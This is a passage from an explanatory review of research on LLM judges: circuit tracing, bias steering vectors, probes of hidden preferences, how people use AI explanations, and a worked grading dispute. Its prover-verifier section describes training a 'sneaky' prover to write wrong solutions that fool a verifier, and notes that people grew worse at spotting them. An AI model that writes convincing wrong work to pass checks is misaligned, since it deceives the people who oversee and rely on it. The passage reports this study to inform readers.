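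Circuit tracing tests or estimates the effect of many connections between the model's parts and keeps the most important ones. The result, called a circuit, shows a route from the prompt to the verdict. *The Validation Gap* (2025) traced circuits for detecting errors in short sums. Some attention heads in these circuits, named consistency heads in the paper, compare the digits of a sum's result with those of the final answer. The paper separately traced the circuits that calculate the sum, since a model can calculate correctly and still miss a wrong answer, as GPT-4 did with Benjamin's books.

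A successful swap shows that changing the states can alter the verdict, but it doesn't show that the judge used the same information to reach its original verdict, a distinction Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) make in *Opening LLM Judges*. Activity inserted by a researcher might affect the verdict by a route that the judge doesn't normally use.

### One judgement, two answers

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge whose answer depends on the form of the question. Gemma 3 12B read two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers are compatible if only a 4 or 5 counts as similar. But the dataset's rating for the pair was at least 4, so both answers understated the similarity.

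To find out where such differences arise, the researchers traced circuits in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models rated whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one statement followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a review was and how helpful a reply was. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on two prompts of the same length that deserve opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. Use the probabilities of the scores to compute an average rating for each.
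2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the gap between the ratings, by multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the rating's sensitivity to the receiving part.
3. Rank the connections by this estimate.
4. Run the model on one prompt while restoring the top connections' activity from the other, and measure how much of the gap returns.

The measure in the last step is

recovery = (rating after restoring − rating before) / (target rating − rating before)

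If the two prompts get ratings of 1.4 and 4.6, and restoring some connections raises the lower rating to 4.4, the recovery is 3.0 / 3.2, or 94%.

Restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all the gap in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. For comparison, the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections. Five connections were enough for the helpfulness task in Gemma 3 27B, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing.

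The method failed in the other four cases. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for reviews and helpfulness recovered almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, recovery rose slowly when the model judged whether one statement followed from another. For reviews, recovery peaked at about 40% before falling.

The prompts also contrasted clear cases, such as five-star and one-star reviews, so the circuits may not explain how a model decides close cases. High recovery doesn't mean a rating is right, because circuits produce mistaken ratings too.

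### A shared evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues traced the circuit for each task again with answers such as "Yes" and "No" instead of ratings. They call the connections that appear in both circuits the latent evaluator, and those in only one the task formatters. On the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, three of the 17 attention heads they analysed were in both circuits, nine were only in the rating circuit and five were only in the yes-or-no circuit. The circuits for different tasks also overlapped, mostly in the middle and late layers.

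By this definition, any two overlapping circuits have a shared evaluator, so the researchers removed the shared parts to test what those parts do. The models' judgements collapsed. Their scores on knowledge tests often fell too, but in four of the five models they generally fell less than when the researchers removed the same number of random parts. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, compared with 20% after random removal. The exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% after random removal, so its shared parts evidently do more than judge.

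This comparison is rough because the researchers set the activity to zero in the knowledge tests, but replaced it with activity from the opposite prompt in their detailed tests of judgement. The replacement pushes the model towards the opposite verdict.

The researchers tested the idea more directly by swapping activity between formats. They recorded the shared evaluator's activity while a model gave a high rating, then inserted it into a run in which the model would otherwise have given a negative answer such as "No". If both formats use the same judgement, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often it did. An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.

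| Model | Grammar | Following from a statement | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The swap worked very well in Qwen2.5 7B, but it changed more than half of the answers in only two of the other 19 cases. Feldhus and colleagues mainly attribute the failures to the formatters, for example when three labels compete for the answer, but they accept that the shared activity might depend on the format in some models. In another test, they took a direction from yes-or-no answers about similarity and added it to the model's states while it rated similarity. This should have raised the ratings, but it had little effect in most models and lowered Qwen2.5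 7B's average from 2.86 to 2.08. The evidence that a single judgement underlies both formats is therefore strong only for Qwen2.5 7B, and it is incomplete even for that model.

The researchers also read ratings from one direction inside the shared evaluator and compared them with human labels. The average computed from the score probabilities matched the labels better than these ratings did in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. A developer who wants better scores can start with that average, which doesn't require access to internal states.

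### Adding and subtracting a bias

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for traces of irrelevant cues in a judge's internal states. One of their test answers correctly says that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. They left answers like this unchanged but added notes, for example that only 19% of previous reviewers had rated the answer highly, or that a known extremist had provided it. Human raters considered the quality of the answers practically the same with and without the notes.

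Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average score of 5.84 on a scale from 1 to 10. Notes about bad reviews lowered the average by 1.56 points, and notes that linked the author to a disliked group lowered it by 0.94. Even notes about good reviews lowered it by 0.46. All seven judges in the study, including GPT-4.1, gave lower scores on average when answers had negative cues.

To find a direction for a bias, the researchers took answers whose scores had changed by at least two points and subtracted the states for the original versions from the states for the altered ones. They summarised the differences as a steering vector, which they could apply at different strengths:

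new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the direction for a negative cue to the judge's internal states made it score unaltered answers as if they had the cue. Subtracting the direction from the states for altered answers brought their scores close to those of the original answers. Random directions of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect. For the cues and open models in these tests, scoring bias therefore has a direction that researchers can add or subtract to change the scores.

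The directions are only partly specific to each bias. The direction for a given bias had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a direction for a different bias, which in turn had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. Some of the overlap may be a general push towards low scores, since the researchers built the directions from cases in which the score had dropped.

Xu and colleagues present steering as a test of causes, not as a way to correct judges. The best steering strength ranged from about 2 to 76, depending on the bias and the layer, and subtracting a direction from an answer that had no cue might make its score too high. When the bias comes from a note about reviewers, deleting the note is simpler.

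The directions may be more useful for warnings. A simple classifier based on them predicted which altered answers would lose at least one point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks held out of training. A language model given only the text reached about 0.63. Detecting that an answer had been altered was easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, but a cue doesn't always change the score, so a cue detector would give many unnecessary warnings.

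### Preferences that the verdict hides

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that picks the wrong answer still has information about the right one. They tested 50 open judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes trained on the judges' internal states matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

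Much of this gain came from answer length. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time on these pairs. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the states, the probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. On a set of pairs balanced for length, the probes were right 68.4% of the time and the verdicts 48.2%. The states therefore held information about people's preferences that was missing from the verdicts, but much less than you would think from the headline figure.

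The table compares the results on five benchmarks. The "length alone" column gives the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdicts, both orders | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |

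Probes helped most on benchmarks where length predicted the labels. They barely helped on JudgeBench, the most relevant of these benchmarks for judging correctness. The judges may have lacked information about correctness, or the information may have been in a form that a simple probe can't extract.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found no gain on two sets of single answers in Indian languages. They had predicted this, because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't be misled by a difference in length between two. But neither the judges' scores nor the probes' was clearly related to the human scores, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. The judges may have been unable to do the task, which would make this a weak test of the prediction.

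In 41 of the judges, the researchers also replaced internal states with those from a run with the two answers reversed. This began to change the verdict about 58% of the way through a typical model's layers. When they applied the model's own output step to earlier layers, they couldn't read the verdict until about 91% of the way through. A layer can therefore affect the verdict before the verdict can be read from it with this method.

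Removing a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction for length from the judges' internal states eliminated their preference for longer answers, but they agreed with people no more often than before.

### Which circuit, and which signal

Two methods that seem sound can find different circuits for the same verdicts. Feldhus and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, an older one that reruns the model to test each connection. On the same ten pairs of prompts, only 2% to 3% of the connections that either method selected appeared in both circuits. The overlap in parts was larger, at 16% in Qwen2.5 7B and 31% in Gemma 3 12B. These overlaps exceed chance, but the circuits are still largely different. A model may have several routes that can produce the same verdict, so a circuit that is sufficient for a verdict isn't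 necessarily the only explanation of it.

Quick estimates can also identify the wrong parts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested a common method that measures how much each part contributes directly to the output. Its ranking of parts correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking they got by disabling parts. The method misses indirect effects, which pass through other parts, and these made up 82% of the biased effect they studied. The procedure in *Judge Circuits* accounts for indirect effects, but its rankings are estimates too.

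Probes learn whatever separates their training examples, which may not be correctness. If the correct answers are written in a confident style and the incorrect ones are full of hedges, a probe could do well by detecting hedges, and would then classify a confidently written mistake as correct. The developer can test for this with correct and incorrect answers written in the same style. It is harder to separate correctness from the model's own confidence, since models tend to be more confident when they are right. The best test is a set of mistakes about which the model was confident, which are also the cases in which a user most needs a warning. Orgad and colleagues found that probes also transfer poorly between tasks, and those that Mukherjee and Sitaram later trained on one benchmark did badly on others.

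The evidence comes mostly from small open models. Xu and colleagues examined the states of models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Mukherjee and Sitaram included models with up to 405 billion, but could intervene only in those that fit in memory. The experiments also focused on judges that answer immediately. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its verdict, so a circuit traced from the final token would cover only the last step.

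### Who can use these methods

The developer of a closed model can inspect its internal states, but customers can't. Anyone with suitable hardware can inspect an open model, though training a probe also requires labelled cases. Mukherjee and Sitaram's simplest probe for a judge with 24 billion parameters had only 41 learned parameters.

A developer who has the labels could also use them to retrain the judge. In one comparison with 256 labels, average accuracy was 55.0% for the original verdicts, 63.4% for probes and 72.4% for lightly retrained judges. But a probe leaves the judge unchanged, so the developer can compare the probe's signal with the judge's verdict and send cases to a person when the two conflict.

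A school that runs an open judge could use these methods to warn a teacher that a note about the author had probably lowered a mark, or that the judge's internal states favoured the essay it didn't choose. The methods can't yet identify which step of a proof is wrong. A customer of a closed judge has to rely on the company to run such tests and publish the error rates, but can still test the judge from outside by changing the prompt. For example, asking Gemma for both a rating and a yes-or-no answer was enough to reveal its inconsistency about the boy and the lake.

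## What explanations do for the people who read them

A teacher who uses an AI judge can seldom inspect its internal states, but she can usually read its rationale. Suppose the judge gives an essay 6 out of 10, with the rationale that the essay "ignores the opposing view". If the rationale helps her understand the verdict, she can predict whether adding a paragraph on that view would raise the mark. If the essay already has such a paragraph, she can notice that the judge is wrong, and she may also be able to work out the mark the essay deserves.

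A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a student may notice a gap in a proof without knowing how many marks to deduct for it. People can also feel well informed, or trust a judge more, without gaining any of these abilities, so researchers have to test each one directly.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers test how well people can predict a model's answers by showing them its answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and asking them to predict its answer to a changed version of the question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model's answer that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it doesn't, the explanation has given the reader a false idea of the model, even though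 the answer about dolphins was right.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to seven changed versions of each of 50 yes-or-no questions. One kind of change turns "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. People predicted the answers better when they had GPT-4's explanations.

Language models that made the same kind of predictions also improved with explanations, by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains may be inflated. On one set of questions, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, which is worse than guessing. It could decline to predict, and this apparently counted as an error, so the explanations may have helped partly by leading it to answer more often.

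Later studies, which also used models as the readers, had conflicting results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 4 to 11 points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of five readers. Training the two models to explain themselves helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because many of the trained models' confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour were wrong. The results may conflict because the studies used different tasks.

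### Noticing a wrong answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read models' answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own probabilities, which people didn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that people didn't get from the explanations.

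Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People's estimates improved when an explanation's wording matched the model's own probability, although the researchers found this by selecting responses in which the two matched.

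The better estimates didn't lead to better answers. Most of the people didn't know enough to answer the multiple-choice questions. When they rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful can therefore help people notice errors without helping them correct those errors. The models are now old, but this limit comes from the readers' lack of knowledge.

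In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had each of 800 people read an AI verdict on whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, together with the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
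|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Some people reported errors in sound reasoning too, so the 39.4% figure overstates how many found the missing step. The survey also asked about errors first, and people who read a rationale without that prompt may notice fewer errors. Phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to report an error but had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

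Missing steps were also the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning. A rationale that omits the real reason for a verdict poses a similar problem, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

Park and colleagues conclude that people trust a system mainly because they agree with its verdict. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), but this doesn't show which caused the other. People may have both agreed with the verdict and trusted the system because they found the reasoning good.

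### Accepting right and wrong answers

In an early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations only made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

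Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the same problem with chatbot answers. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers had an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | People's average accuracy |
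|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased people's agreement with Theta by 11 points when it was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong, so average accuracy rose slightly. If those effects held for other models, explanations would raise people's accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 30% of the time. But people couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones. On average, they rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

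Sources worked better, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so this difference doesn't measure the benefit of reading them.

Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when its explanation did not. Contradictions therefore helped people reject wrong answers, but people still agreed most of the time.

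Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the US law school admission test. People were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. The published figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than it did. They still rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers. Each group had only about 20 people, if the reported statistics are read in the usual way.

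### Showing people an AI judge's work

The most relevant experiment for AI judges is in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025). Participants decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI judge had already searched the web, selected quotations, written its reasoning and given a verdict. Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of this work or none of it.

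The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the judge was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time. People who worked alone were right on 71.3% of the sentences the judge got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. People who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right on 79.3% and 64.0%, respectively. The improvement on sentences the judge got wrong could be due to chance, but accuracy on them did not fall.

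People who saw both the judge's reasoning and its verdict were right on 86% of the sentences the judge got right. On the sentences it got wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. But the judge was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences, so people would usually gain by following it there.

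The researchers also combined the judge's confident verdicts with people's majority votes on the other sentences. This method was 89.3% accurate when people worked without the quotations and 91.3% accurate when they had them, compared with 87.7% for the judge alone. Some of the gain with quotations may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the same method reached 90.3% with experienced people who had no help. By then the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing people the judge's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate.

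A school could similarly show teachers the passages that matter for a mark before showing them the judge's reasoning and verdict. It would have to repeat the test as its teachers gained experience.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a theory of why explanations help in some studies and not in others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

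1. To do better than both the AI and a person working alone, the person has to accept the AI's right answers and replace at least some of its wrong ones.
2. For that, the person needs a way to tell which answers are wrong.
3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which seldom shows whether the answer is right.
4. So explanations produce this kind of improvement only when they let the person check the answer with less effort than solving the problem would take.

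The main example is a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, a person would have to solve the maze to check this. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to follow it. But a path that runs into a wall doesn't show that there is no other way through. A single path also can't show which of three exits is closest, since the person would need the shortest path to each.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. By their classification, explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

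Fok and Weld found this pattern by classifying studies whose results had already been published, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be. They also classified the explanations for logic questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues as impossible to check. But the 2026 result on similar questions suggests that a good enough argument can let some readers check the answer, so how well an explanation is written may matter more than the kind of task it concerns.

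On this theory, a rationale can be useful for a single decision even if it isn't faithful to how the judge reached it. A mathematician may guess a theorem from a picture and later prove it by algebra, and readers can use the proof to check the theorem even though she didn't find it that way. Faithfulness matters more for predicting other verdicts. Readers can't tell from a sound argument for one essay's mark that the judge would have given the same essay a lower mark under a different student's name.

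Fok and Weld also argue that accepting advice that turns out to be wrong should not always count as a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it errs. They would judge a person's reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better, given what the person knew at the time.

The theory gives different results for three common kinds of rationale:

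- **A cited source.** If a judge accepts the claim that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a sentence from a trusted biography, reading the sentence settles the matter. The reader still has to look, which most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did. The source also has to be trustworthy, and the quotation mustn't leave out a correction in the next sentence.
- **A worked calculation.** When GPT-4 accepted the wrong total for Benjamin's books, anyone could have found the mistake by adding up the subtotals it had listed. If it had left out the philosophy books, its total would have matched its working, and the reader would have had to go back to the question to find the error.
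- **A judgement of style.** If a judge prefers a story for its vivid images, a reader can check that the images are there, but not that they make the story better. Quotations don't help much either. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that highlights the praise can make its wrong verdict of "positive" look well supported.

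A rationale about style can still be useful. A reader who dislikes ornate prose may learn from the rationale that the judge rewards it, and can then disregard the verdict without showing that it is wrong.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

Developers can also train models to make their work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether they were correct. Each round of training had two steps:

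1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including convincing incorrect ones from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover, and no sneaky prover can fool it. Real models only approach this, but as training went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

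The researchers also tested whether people benefited, by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder for people to judge, and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end they were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

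Readable solutions were less accurate, a drop the researchers call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 20 points, from 80% of answers correct to 60%. Whether readability is worth the lost accuracy depends on how well people can check the answers. Suppose readers accept 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones from the more accurate model, but 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones from the more readable model. Out of 1,000 answers from each model, they would accept 640 right and 120 wrong answers from the accurate one, and 570 right and 40 wrong answers from the readable one. The readable model would give them fewer right answers, but 93% of the answers they accepted from it would be right, compared with 84% from the accurate model.

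Kim and Lee tried to avoid losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other learned to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after it, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with much the same method that Kirchner and colleagues used. The rewritten solutions were shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check.

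Both methods need problems with known answers, so they can't easily teach a judge to write checkable rationales about essays. They can also produce models that are good at deception. In a pilot study, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study had design flaws. People are also less dependable than the theory assumes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

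### A disputed grade

AI marking is already fast enough for real courses. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 marked sixty handwritten university exams in about 45 minutes. Suppose an AI marker gives a student 5 out of 8 for a problem about a block sliding down a slope, with this rationale: "Wrong sign for the acceleration, −2. Direction of friction not stated, −1." The student thinks their solution is correct and appeals.

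The student can compare the rationale with the script. The script takes downhill as positive, while the official solution takes uphill as positive, so the script's opposite sign is correct. The student has found an error in the rationale, but can't tell whether the course requires a statement about friction or whether the judge treats other students the same way.

The teacher can correct the grade without knowing what went wrong inside the judge. She knows that either direction is acceptable, so she restores two marks. The rubric doesn't mention a statement about friction. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) complained similarly about an AI that "took points off for things not in the rubric". But *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* notes that conventions for marking proofs are often implicit, and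 the same may be true here. If the teacher told the class that such statements were required, she can keep that deduction and give 7 out of 8.

The developer has 80 correct solutions from earlier exams, 40 with downhill as positive and 40 with uphill as positive. The judge deducted marks for the sign in 30 of the downhill solutions but in only two of the uphill ones. The developer then rewrites the disputed solution with uphill as positive, changing nothing else, and the judge gives it 7. The rationale was therefore faithful, since the judge did deduct two marks for the sign, but the judge was wrong to treat the sign as an error. The developer can now find other students who lost marks in this way and didn't appeal. The teacher has to decide whether the statement about friction should be worth a mark, which the test data can't settle.

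If the dispute concerned an essay, all three would learn less. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, the average essay mark was 66.3 from people and 52.4 from AI judges without a marking scheme. A developer with these figures could tell a student who got 54 that the judges are about 14 marks too harsh on average, but not that the student's essay deserves 68. Showing the judges five marked examples raised their average to 64.0 but also squeezed their marks into a narrower range than the human marks. A judge can also give marks in the usual range without recognising which essays are better.

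A second human opinion wouldn't settle the matter either, because the human markers' rankings barely agreed. By the standard formula for combining markers, even the average marks from five markers would correlate at only about 0.22 with the average marks from another five.
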